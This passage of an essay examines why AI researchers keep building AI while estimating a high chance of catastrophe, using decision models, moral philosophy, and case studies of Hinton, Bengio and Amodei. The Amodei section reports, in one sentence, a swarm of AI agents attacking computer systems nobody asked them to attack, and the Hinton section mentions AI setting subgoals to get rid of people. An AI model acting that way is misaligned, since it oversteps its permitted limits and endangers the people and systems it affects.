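| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Two people who both put the risk at 10 percent can therefore disagree about whether to build AI just because they have different attitudes to money. If AI would only make people richer, someone in the top row should accept the risk and someone in the second row should refuse it, even for unlimited wealth. If AI would also halve the death rate, both should accept. Longer life matters so much because, unlike money, it doesn't lose value in these models as people get more of it.

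Jones points out that rich people should be less willing than poor people to take such gambles. At a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average values a year of life at 69 times her yearly consumption, so she would lose far more from a 1 percent risk of death than she would gain from 10 percent growth. A highly paid AI researcher who says that prosperity justifies the danger is therefore more convincing if she means other people's prosperity.

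These limits may be too high for many people. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse.

### Later instead of never

Both Bostrom's 97 percent and the limits in Jones's table come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. A society could also wait until the technology is safer, and Jones notes that this may be the best choice. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he reported that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

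In Bostrom's own model of delay, waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but some people die of other causes in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. People who care only about how many years they can expect to live should wait eight months. If they also care 3 percent less about each successive year, they should wait 2.6 years, because the distant centuries that AI might give them matter less. If they discount the future this way but expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, they should not wait at all. The risk and the rate of safety progress are the same in all three cases.

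Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, when researchers can test the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects.

His model probably overstates the harm of waiting, though. It uses a 2.5 percent (1 in 40) chance of dying each year for the average person, treating the risk as the same at every age. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age.

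The next table shows how much this matters if the risk from AI is 10 percent now and would be 9 percent in a year.

| Chance of dying from other causes within the year | Chance of surviving if AI arrives now | Chance of surviving if AI arrives in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (a very old or sick person) | 90% | 81.9% |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's average person) | 90% | 88.7% |
| 0.8% (the actual world average) | 90% | 90.3% |
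| 0.2% (a typical American in their twenties or thirties) | 90% | 90.8% |

The results support Carlsmith's argument that even selfish people would probably do better to wait. A young researcher who wants AI to cure aging should prefer to wait a year rather than get it immediately. If her yearly risk of death stayed at 0.2 percent and the AI risk kept falling by a tenth each year, she should wait about 15 years, until the AI risk was around 2 percent. Her 85-year-old grandfather might reasonably want AI at once. Bostrom notes that people also care about relatives of other ages, but he thinks concern for parents and concern for children roughly cancel out.

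Someone who cares about future generations should wait longer still, since extinction would also prevent those people from living. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concluded that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept an even higher risk. Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his calculation, but in a reply to critics below the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that leaving them out is the correct moral view. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that counting years of healthy life ignores that people may not want the world to end, even if they will never meet their descendants. Another reader complained that Bostrom gave too little attention to other ways of extending life, and Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine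 would make it sensible to wait longer for AI.

Researchers who accept the risk also have to assume that humanity will not face many more like it. *On extinction risk over time and AI* warns that a society that keeps accepting such risks will almost certainly die out. Ten 10 percent risks, for instance, leave a 35 percent chance of survival. A commenter replied that success with AI might make the world so safe that no more such risks would follow.

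Delay matters for Nora because her cheaper training method probably affects when powerful AI arrives more than whether it does. Suppose it brings superintelligence forward by one hour. If superintelligence could prevent all deaths and has a 90 percent chance of going well, she saves about 6,400 lives on average. But if an extra year of safety research would lower the risk by one percentage point, losing an hour of it leads to about 9,100 expected deaths. On these assumptions, she does more harm than good if safety research lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 points a year. She could sincerely believe that it lowers the risk by less, and nobody knows the true figure.

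### Wanting to see it happen

Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes remarks from June 2025 in which he said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make the *Terminator* films real. He said he then realized that the technology was coming whether or not he worked on it, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

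A month later, while presenting xAI's chatbot Grok 4, Musk predicted that AI far smarter than humans would most likely be good for humanity. Even if it wasn't, he said, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", according to Fortune (2025).

The first remark combines a belief that Musk is replaceable with a wish to take part. If AI will arrive at the same time and be equally dangerous whatever he does, even a mild wish to take part is enough reason to do so. But this belief is less plausible for him than for a junior engineer, since few others could have started a company on that scale.

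Wanting to see superintelligence is a weaker reason to build it, because people who don't work on it would see it too. This reason makes sense mainly for someone who expects to die before others build it. An offhand comment at a product launch is also weak evidence of why someone chose a career.

Still, curiosity is a common motive in science. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once gave the appeal of discovery as a reason for continuing his research. People can pursue something that fascinates them while believing it may kill them. Mountaineers climb the deadliest peaks knowing how many climbers have died there, although, unlike AI researchers, they mostly risk their own lives.

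### Welcoming a successor

In remarks quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which software learns from rewards), imagined AI systems taking over and killing everyone, and asked whether it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He said that humans had succeeded many predecessors and that it was "kind of arrogant" to think our form should last forever. In an argument about the same subject, Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over future digital life.

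If a researcher welcomes AI successors, the loss L in the decision rule is smaller for her than for most people, and may even be a gain. She could put her p(doom) at 90 percent and still work as hard as she can to speed AI up. An observer who assumed that she feared extinction would wrongly infer that she thought it unlikely. People can make a similar mistake when they infer beliefs from bets without accounting for state-dependent utility.

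Sutton asked a question and did not say that killing everyone would be acceptable, nor would his argument show that it is. Even if humans have no right to remain the most intelligent species forever, the people now alive can still object to AI killing them, just as a mother who hopes her children will surpass her can object to them murdering her.

### A job, a family and a mortgage

Many researchers probably stay for more ordinary reasons, such as liking their colleagues, enjoying the problems they work on or having children in a local school. Carlsmith, for example, accepted Anthropic shares partly for his family's sake. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes engineers who earn six- or seven-figure salaries and hope for fame or power if their company wins, though this is an outside critic's description of their motives.

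Nora may agree that a perfectly impartial person would resign, but feel no duty to be that impartial. Two works from 1982 offer her some support.

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that people do not always have to do whatever produces the best outcome. He proposed an agent-centered prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests and projects more weight than other people's. Everyone naturally cares about their own life out of proportion to its importance to the world, and Scheffler thought morality should take account of this. In his version, people may count their own losses M times over, where M is greater than one, so they may choose a worse outcome if it is worse by no more than M times what they would lose by choosing the better one.

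Suppose Nora causes 800 expected deaths by staying, as in the earlier calculation, and leaving would cost her a tenth of everything that makes her life worth living. If we ignore any benefits of her work, she needs an M of at least 8,000 to justify staying. Scheffler did not give a value for M, but someone with an M of 8,000 would hardly ever have to make a sacrifice for anyone. If her work were a thousand times less dangerous, an M of 8 would be enough.

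Susan Wolf's essay "Moral Saints" is about people whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all her time feeding the hungry has none left for reading novels, playing the oboe or improving her tennis. Wolf thought such a life would lack much of what makes people interesting and admirable. She was glad that neither she nor those she cared about most were moral saints. She concluded that being as moral as possible is not an ideal everyone has good reason to pursue, and that a person can be wonderful without it.

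Wolf's oboist fails to feed the hungry, but she doesn't take their food. Nora's colleague who detects tumors is in a similar position if she could switch to AI safety research but prefers medicine. Unlike Nora, who adds to the danger herself, the colleague is declining to reduce a danger that other people create, and Scheffler and Wolf both give her good reason to think this is permissible.

Shelly Kagan raised this problem for Scheffler in 1984. Scheffler's prerogative depends only on how much worse the outcome is and how much the agent would have to give up, so it does not distinguish between harming people and failing to help them. If it allows someone to keep $10,000 that could have saved a stranger's life, Kagan argued, it also allows her to kill someone to gain $10,000. Scheffler could avoid this by limiting the prerogative to failures to help, but then it wouldn't cover Nora's work.

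People impose small risks on one another all the time, and few think it wrong to drive to a concert, but Nora's 20 expected deaths a year are a much larger risk. American drivers kill a little over 7,000 pedestrians a year, about one for every 32,000 licensed drivers, so it takes about 640,000 drivers to cause 20 deaths. Drivers also follow rules that voters can change, and most of the people they endanger use the roads too.

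Nora might reply that no individual has much to complain about, because she adds only one in ten million to each person's risk of death, while resigning would mean giving up a career she loves. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick defended judging risks this way, by comparing individual people's complaints without adding them together. But, as with Glover's bandits, everyone who contributes could give the same excuse. Anyone could reasonably complain about the 10 percent risk of death to which the contributors together expose each person.

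A researcher who loves the work has a better defense if she also believes that the people she endangers will probably gain from AI. She still has to consider whether the benefits justify the risk, whether waiting would be better, and whether she may decide this for other people, and her love of the work doesn't help her settle those questions.

Nora may still believe her 10 percent estimate and be acting consistently with her values. A critic who thinks her career is not worth endangering other people can say she is acting wrongly without accusing her of lying about the risk.

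## Hinton and Bengio: changing course late

So far, Nora has kept the same beliefs throughout her career. Real researchers change their minds, and some accept an argument years before acting on it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and won the 2018 Turing Award for it with Yann LeCun. In 2023 both began to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Each has publicly described his earlier thinking, so outsiders can ask whether he changed his beliefs or only began to act on them.

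### Hinton in 2015

Hinton was 67 and working at Google when he gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting on AI in London. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) records a conversation he had there with Nick Bostrom. Hinton expected AI to match human intelligence "no sooner than 2070" and thought that political systems would use it to terrorize people. Bostrom asked him why he was doing the research, in that case. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

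The reporter then asked Hinton whether people could control such an AI. He compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother, but only because of biology, and that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Eight years before he left Google, Hinton already expected AI to cause serious harm and doubted that it could be controlled. But he thought this would happen no sooner than 2070, when he was unlikely to be alive.

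That forecast was unusually firm. The same article mentions a poll of AI researchers whose median answer gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050, and Richard Sutton gave it a 25 percent chance by 2030. Someone unsure of the date would have allowed for an early arrival, the case in which work on control is urgent. Still, Hinton had watched neural networks disappoint people for most of his life. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that he used to think the work might succeed a century later. Audacy's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to warn about the ‘dangers’* reports that as late as 2021 he told graduates in Mumbai that robots taking over was "a very long way off".

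### A much nearer date

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). His accounts of the earlier estimate vary, and Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity* quotes him as saying he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more. In May he announced that he had left Google, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

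Rothman describes two things that changed Hinton's view. First, ChatGPT was able to explain a joke Hinton had written to Fox News, "Fox News is an oxy moron", including both the insult and the pun on the drug OxyContin. Second, in his last years at Google, Hinton had tried to design chips that would store what they learned in their physical connections, as a brain does. They would use little power, but nobody could copy their knowledge to another machine. He came to believe that ordinary digital systems have a greater advantage, because ten thousand copies of a network can each learn something different and then share all of it.

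Hinton learned nothing new from either discovery about whether people could control a smarter machine. He used the example of the baby and its mother again when he discussed that question in December 2024, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*.

A person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe within a given period can rise sharply just because they expect powerful AI sooner. Suppose Hinton always thought that AI smarter than people would have a one in five chance of destroying humanity. If he had once thought such AI had a 2 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, he would have put the chance of a catastrophe by then at 0.4 percent. In the Nobel interview he gave it about a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, which would raise his estimate of a catastrophe to 10 percent. The one in five and 2 percent figures are invented, but they show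 how someone's estimate can rise 25-fold without their thinking the technology any more dangerous.

Hinton's conduct changed at about the same time as his forecast. He said he resigned to speak freely about the dangers, though Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, notes that he also gave his age as a reason. He was 75, and Google had paid $44 million for his company ten years earlier, so resigning, as a signal of his beliefs, was a much smaller sacrifice for him than for Coxon. He has kept warning people since, including at a briefing for US senators in September 2026. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his view that an AI might set itself subgoals that make it "want to get rid of people".

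### What counts as akrasia

"Too sweet" sounds like a confession of weakness. Whether it was one depends on what Hinton thought he ought to do.

In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), the American philosopher Donald Davidson defined akrasia as intentionally acting against one's own all-things-considered judgment while believing that one could do otherwise. In his example, a man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He reasons that skipping one night won't harm them and that getting up may ruin his sleep. He concludes that he should stay in bed, but gets up and brushes them anyway.

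The example shows that akrasia does not always involve giving in to pleasure. A researcher is also akratic if she concludes that she would do the most good by staying at an AI company but resigns because her friends make her feel guilty.

Davidson asked how akrasia, or acting against one's own best judgment, is possible when people normally do what they judge best. He answered that it involves two judgments. The first is relative to a person's reasons, such as "given everything I know, leaving would be better". The second is unconditional and leads to action. An akratic researcher makes the first judgment but then judges simply that staying is better. She doesn't contradict herself, because the two judgments have different forms, but she breaks a basic rule of rationality, which is to do what all of one's reasons, taken together, support.

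A 10 percent credence is only one of those reasons. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls how the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed in 1939 about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi put it at about 10 percent and thought the cautious response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take every precaution. Fermi may have been unwise, but he didn't act against his own judgment, because he never thought he should do what Szilard did.

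In "Intention and Weakness of Will" (1999), the British philosopher Richard Holton instead defined weakness of will as giving up a resolution too easily. By "resolution" he means an intention that a person forms to resist temptations she expects to feel later.

Suppose Nora resolves to quit if her company releases a model that fails its safety tests. A year later it does, just before her shares vest. She thinks it over, decides that the tests were too strict, and stays. She now sincerely believes that staying is best, so she isn't akratic by Davidson's definition. But if the shares changed her mind, she is weak-willed by Holton's, because she made the resolution to protect herself from that kind of pressure. If she had instead learned that the tests were faulty, it would have been reasonable to change her plan. A researcher who stays while believing all along that she should leave, but who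 never resolves to, is akratic without having broken any resolution.

### Regret, resolutions and excuses

Outsiders can't observe a person's judgment, but they may see signs of it. She may regret having done what she already thought was wrong, rather than regret making a mistake. She may have announced a resolution and then dropped it without learning anything new. She may also defend herself with excuses she doesn't seem to accept.

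Newspapers have reported more regret from Hinton than he admits to. Prakash reported in May 2023 that Hinton regretted his life's work. Six months later Rothman wrote that Hinton did not, and that he had answered a journalist's question about it with a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". Bengio similarly complained that a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, when he had never said so.

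In December 2024 Hinton drew a distinction close to Davidson's. CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that he denied having "guilty regret", which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, and only wished he had thought about safety earlier. If that is accurate, he was not akratic, because he did not act against his own judgment at the time.

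A year later Hinton gave a reason that is harder to accept. *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) quotes him as saying that he "wasn't very aware of the risks" when he was helping to develop AI. That may well be true of the 1980s, but in 2015 he told Bostrom that governments would use AI for terror, and he stayed at Google for more than seven years after that. He could hardly say that nobody had raised the question. He could still deny acting against his own judgment, since he might have thought that the discoveries were worth the harm or that his research made no difference to it.

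There is no public sign that Hinton ever resolved to stop. The closest thing is his remark in the Nobel interview that he had always thought superintelligence was far off and "we could worry about it later". He followed that plan and began to worry when superintelligence seemed close. The plan was weak because making AI safe may take decades, so someone who waits until AI is near may start too late. Sun also quotes him as saying that there may not be enough time left to work out how to coexist with AI, and that he regrets this a bit.

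The best evidence that Hinton was uneasy is how he talked about his reasons for doing the research. In 2015 he mentioned "the usual arguments" for it but set them aside. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't, and people don't usually call a reason an excuse if they are fully satisfied with it.

By December 2025, though, he was using the same point as a serious defense. In the conversation Sun reports, he said that without Newton or Einstein science would have been delayed a lot, but that without him AI "might have been delayed a week or two". This appeal to replaceability may be too modest. Even if it is right, a week matters if it is used for safety research. On the earlier assumption that a year of such research lowers extinction risk by one percentage point, losing a week leads to about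 1.5 million expected deaths. But hardly anyone worked on AI safety in the 1980s, so a delay then might have pushed back the safety research as well and gained nothing.

### Bengio knew the arguments

Bengio began his research career in 1986 and says he thought only about the science for most of it. He writes in his essay that AI's growing commercial importance made him think about its effects on society. He helped produce a declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and he wanted a ban on autonomous weapons and laws against discrimination by algorithms.

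Bengio also read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on how people could lose control of advanced AI. He wrote that he could follow its arguments intellectually but had not yet taken in what they meant "emotionally for me and my own career". He thought it was good that some people studied safety, but he kept working on giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

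When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he was now 90 percent confident it would take 5 to 20 years. He told Time that his first reaction was "visceral" and that it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

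Bengio acted within months. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, although researchers, "myself included until now", were racing to build one. He then changed what he worked on. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is developing an AI meant to be honest and to act as a check on other systems. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars.

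Like Hinton, Bengio changed his forecast before he changed his behavior. If he sincerely expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, his decision to continue his research in 2019 is easy to explain. Unlike Hinton, he says he also mishandled the arguments.

### Believing what one needs to believe

Bengio described his earlier self more harshly in October 2026, when he told researchers in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning". He said he had been unable to face the thought that his life's work could do harm, and had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. After ChatGPT, he wrote, the "cognitive dissonance" (the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's conduct) became too much.

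Motivated reasoning means letting a wish for a certain conclusion affect how one seeks and judges evidence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda demonstrated it in an experiment published in 1987. She asked students to read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, coffee drinking made no such difference.

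Kunda later argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a case that seems reasonable to them. Before 2022 it was easy to make a case that AI was no threat, since the systems in Bengio's laboratory were so much less capable than people. ChatGPT made it much harder. This would explain why he changed his mind when he did. But an unbiased researcher waiting for better evidence would have changed his mind at the same time, so the timing doesn't show that Bengio was biased.

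More tellingly, he wrote in his 2023 essay that when ChatGPT appeared, he had already spent more than two years on a method that might give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked. This gave him better grounds than most people for thinking that human-level AI could come soon, but he apparently did not draw that conclusion until another group's product startled him. Perhaps he did not want to draw it, or perhaps he never considered what his own work implied about the timing.

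A researcher who reasons in this way acts on her beliefs, so she is not akratic. The fault is in how she came to hold those beliefs. If she openly puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, wishful thinking has not made her ignore the danger, but it may still affect her other premises. She may be too quick to accept that the danger is decades away, that her own contribution is tiny or that her company is the responsible one. Her decision depends on these premises, so critics should examine them more closely than the 10 percent.

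Self-deception is a more serious charge. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes self-deceived people as holding a false belief because their wishes distorted how they treated the evidence, even though the evidence they already had pointed the other way. Others think self-deceived people must also know the truth at some level and hide it from themselves. In his 2026 letter, Bengio comes close to claiming this second kind, since he says he couldn't face the facts. But he had read Russell's arguments when he could have avoided them. In 2023 he also wrote that it had never crossed his mind to ask whether some knowledge was too dangerous to share, which sounds more like thoughtlessness than hiding the truth from himself.

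The two accounts also had different purposes. In 2023 Bengio was trying to understand why good scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2026 he was urging researchers who care about safety to leave the leading companies, and his argument is stronger if he once fell into the same trap. The later account may still be true, but people remember their past beliefs imperfectly, and someone who has changed his mind can easily come to think he must have known all along.

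Bengio wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". A person who concludes that something is unsafe despite wanting to believe it is safe deserves more trust than one who hoped for that conclusion. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because Bengio has since built an organization and a public role around the danger.

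### Accepting a claim without living by it

Bengio's remark that he understood the risk only intellectually suggests half-belief. Two philosophers have given different accounts of such states.

In "Alief and Belief" (2008), Tamar Gendler considers visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. They believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble. Gendler introduced the word "alief" for the automatic mix of impressions, feelings and impulses that makes them want to get off. An alief can survive any amount of evidence because it is a habitual reaction rather than a conclusion.

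An AI researcher may be in the reverse position. She believes her work is dangerous, but everything around her feels safe. Her office is pleasant, the models are polite, and nothing she has trained has killed anyone. Her alief would explain why she feels no dread when she starts a training run. It explains her career less well, because people don't accept job offers or move to San Francisco by reflex. For that, the missing dread would have to influence her deliberate decisions, for example by making the risk seem less important than the salary whenever she compares them.

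Eric Schwitzgebel prefers to call the belief itself incomplete. His paper "Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs" (2010) includes the case of Juliet, a white professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she expects less of Black students before they speak, and she is surprised when one makes a clever remark. Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something means being disposed to act, feel and reason in a range of ways that fit it. Juliet has some of these dispositions and lacks others, so he thinks it is wrong to say simply that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't.

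The same could be true of a researcher who says "10 percent" whenever someone asks and can defend the figure, but never considers it when she plans her work, feels no unease as the models improve and would be astonished if one did something terrible. If so, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether she "really" believes it. A sceptic would be right that something is missing, though she isn't lying when she gives the figure.

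It is hard to tell from outside whether someone only half-believes in a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, because a person who fully believes in it still sees a 90 percent chance that things will turn out well. She will save for retirement, make plans with her children and spend most days thinking about something else. Half-belief would be much easier to detect in someone who claimed to be 90 percent sure of catastrophe.

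The age of Bengio's grandson is a clue to which account fits Bengio. In August 2023, Bengio wrote that the boy, then 20 months old, was very present in his thoughts. The boy must have been born around the end of 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released, and during that year Bengio continued his research as before. Having a grandchild to worry about was evidently not enough to make him change course. Once Bengio expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, it would arrive before the boy turned 22, and the argument he had accepted in the abstract now concerned someone he loved. The new forecast probably changed both his credence and how strongly he felt it, but we can't tell from what he wrote how much each one changed.

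### The missing mood

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suspect that half-belief is common among the people building AI. They give their explanation in the book's online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, and present much of it as a guess.

They first argue that the field has become used to extreme risks. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers trade estimates of 10 percent or more in casual conversation. For over two decades from the 1950s, anesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, and doctors likewise became used to this rate, which they considered low because surgery had worse complications. When they adopted simple monitoring standards in the 1980s, deaths fell to about a hundredth of that level.

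Yudkowsky and Soares also blame optimism. People who found companies tend to overestimate their chances and become attached to an attractive idea that seems to make the hard problem easy. Someone who can't deny the risk but doesn't want to alarm anyone may put it at 20 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an estimate to the assurances of a contractor who has never built a bridge. If they are right, these researchers believe there is a danger but understate it.

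Their third explanation is that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect to happen can differ. Their main example is Sam Altman's remark in 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there will be great companies". They doubt that someone who pictured the deaths of his friends and their children would put it like that. The remark expresses no grief, horror or urge to prevent the disaster, an absence they call a "missing mood", a term from the economist Bryan Caplan.

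Caplan had used the idea for a different purpose. In 2016 he complained that people who favor wars seldom show sorrow for the innocent people those wars will kill. He took this as a sign that they had not weighed the costs properly, not that they secretly opposed those wars. Likewise, a researcher who jokes about extinction may believe the risk is real but be callous or careless about it.

The first explanation that Yudkowsky and Soares offer also weakens the third. The anesthetists were calm about their death rate, but nobody thinks they doubted that patients died, since they had watched it happen. Years of familiarity had made the deaths seem normal. If familiarity can make doctors calm about deaths they have seen, it can also make researchers calm about a disaster that is still hypothetical, so their calm isn't evidence that they don't believe in it.

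Many professions also teach people to hide what they feel. A surgeon who tells a family that an operation has a 10 percent chance of killing the patient speaks calmly because panic would help nobody. An AI researcher in an interview has similar reasons to stay calm, and may also fear that visible distress would make her look unbalanced. Feelings also don't grow in proportion to the number of people at risk. The supplement quotes Yudkowsky's 2006 observation that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer will discuss human extinction "with perfect calm". He was describing people in general, so his observation doesn't distinguish people who build AI from everyone else.

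Hinton talks calmly about AI even though he takes its dangers seriously. Two of his wives died of cancer. He told Rothman that the second of them, Jackie, had been "incredibly rational" about her illness, and that they had studied the statistics together before choosing her treatments. He compared this with the choice between denial and stoicism about AI. He said everyone's first reaction to AI is that we must stop it, just as everyone's first reaction to cancer is to ask how to cut it out, but sometimes that is a fantasy and people have to make the outcome less awful. One can dispute that stopping AI is a fantasy, but anyone who judged Hinton only by his tone or the Piaf song would badly misjudge how seriously he takes the danger.

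Suppose 80 percent of researchers who fully believe in the risk sound calm when they discuss it, compared with 95 percent of those who only half believe. An observer who starts with even odds and hears a calm researcher should lower the probability of full belief from 50 to 46 percent. Hearing distress would be more informative, raising the probability to 80 percent, as long as few people fake it. Bengio expressed the kind of distress Yudkowsky and Soares were looking for when he wrote that it was "truly horrible" to entertain these thoughts and that on some days he wished he could brush them away. His distress is stronger evidence that he fully believes in the risk than Hinton's composure is evidence that Hinton does not.

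It would be more useful to know whether a calm researcher changes her plans when her estimate changes. If she says the risk has doubled, or will arrive ten years sooner, and her plans stay the same, the number may have little connection with the rest of her thinking. Hinton and Bengio pass this test for 2023, when both revised their estimates and changed their work. The test is easier for a 75-year-old with money and a professor who can choose his own research than for an engineer with a mortgage, who might believe just as firmly but have fewer ways to show it.

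## Amodei: warning of catastrophe while running an AI company

Hinton and Bengio began to warn about AI decades after they started building it. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger before he had a job in the field, and he is now chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies closest to building what he warns about. Critics often accuse him of not meaning his warnings, since he stands to gain a fortune if people believe AI is extremely powerful. He also can't say, as Nora can, that one person's work hardly matters.

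### Thirteen years of statements

On October 27, 2013, Amodei joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a discussion of how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. The written record is 62 pages long, and Alexander treats the discussion as the start of Amodei's public concern. Amodei was a biologist at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet.

Amodei moved into AI in 2014. Two years later he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about practical accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it to be careful. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast, "I mainly work on safety." The safety team then consisted of him and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to get ahead. He wanted newcomers to the field to cooperate, and he hoped this was possible.

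That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. In a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

Amodei also did as much as almost anyone to start the race he feared. At OpenAI he led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and helped show that language models improve predictably as they grow. In 2021 he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. The company had a working version of its model, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and a year later it advertised a new version as better than its rivals' models on most common tests.

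In a 2023 podcast interview with the investor Logan Bartlett, Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. His estimate included misuse of AI by people and countries as well as AI going wrong by itself. In 2025 he told Axios the chance of things going "really, really badly" was 25 percent. Neither figure is specific to extinction or to a time period, so he may be less worried about extinction than Hubinger, who put its probability above 10 percent within a decade.

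Amodei's tone was more balanced in a 19,000-word essay from January 2026. Semafor reports that he warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks, and that he thought AI able to transform the world could be two years away.

On September 12, 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His two reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

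According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. The company went public on November 19. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would slow the leading companies down, but called a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI can be built safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

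### Six weeks, or two to three days

The November essay also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

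The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI, was less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods while the training run waits, so the AI model starts training later but should learn more efficiently.

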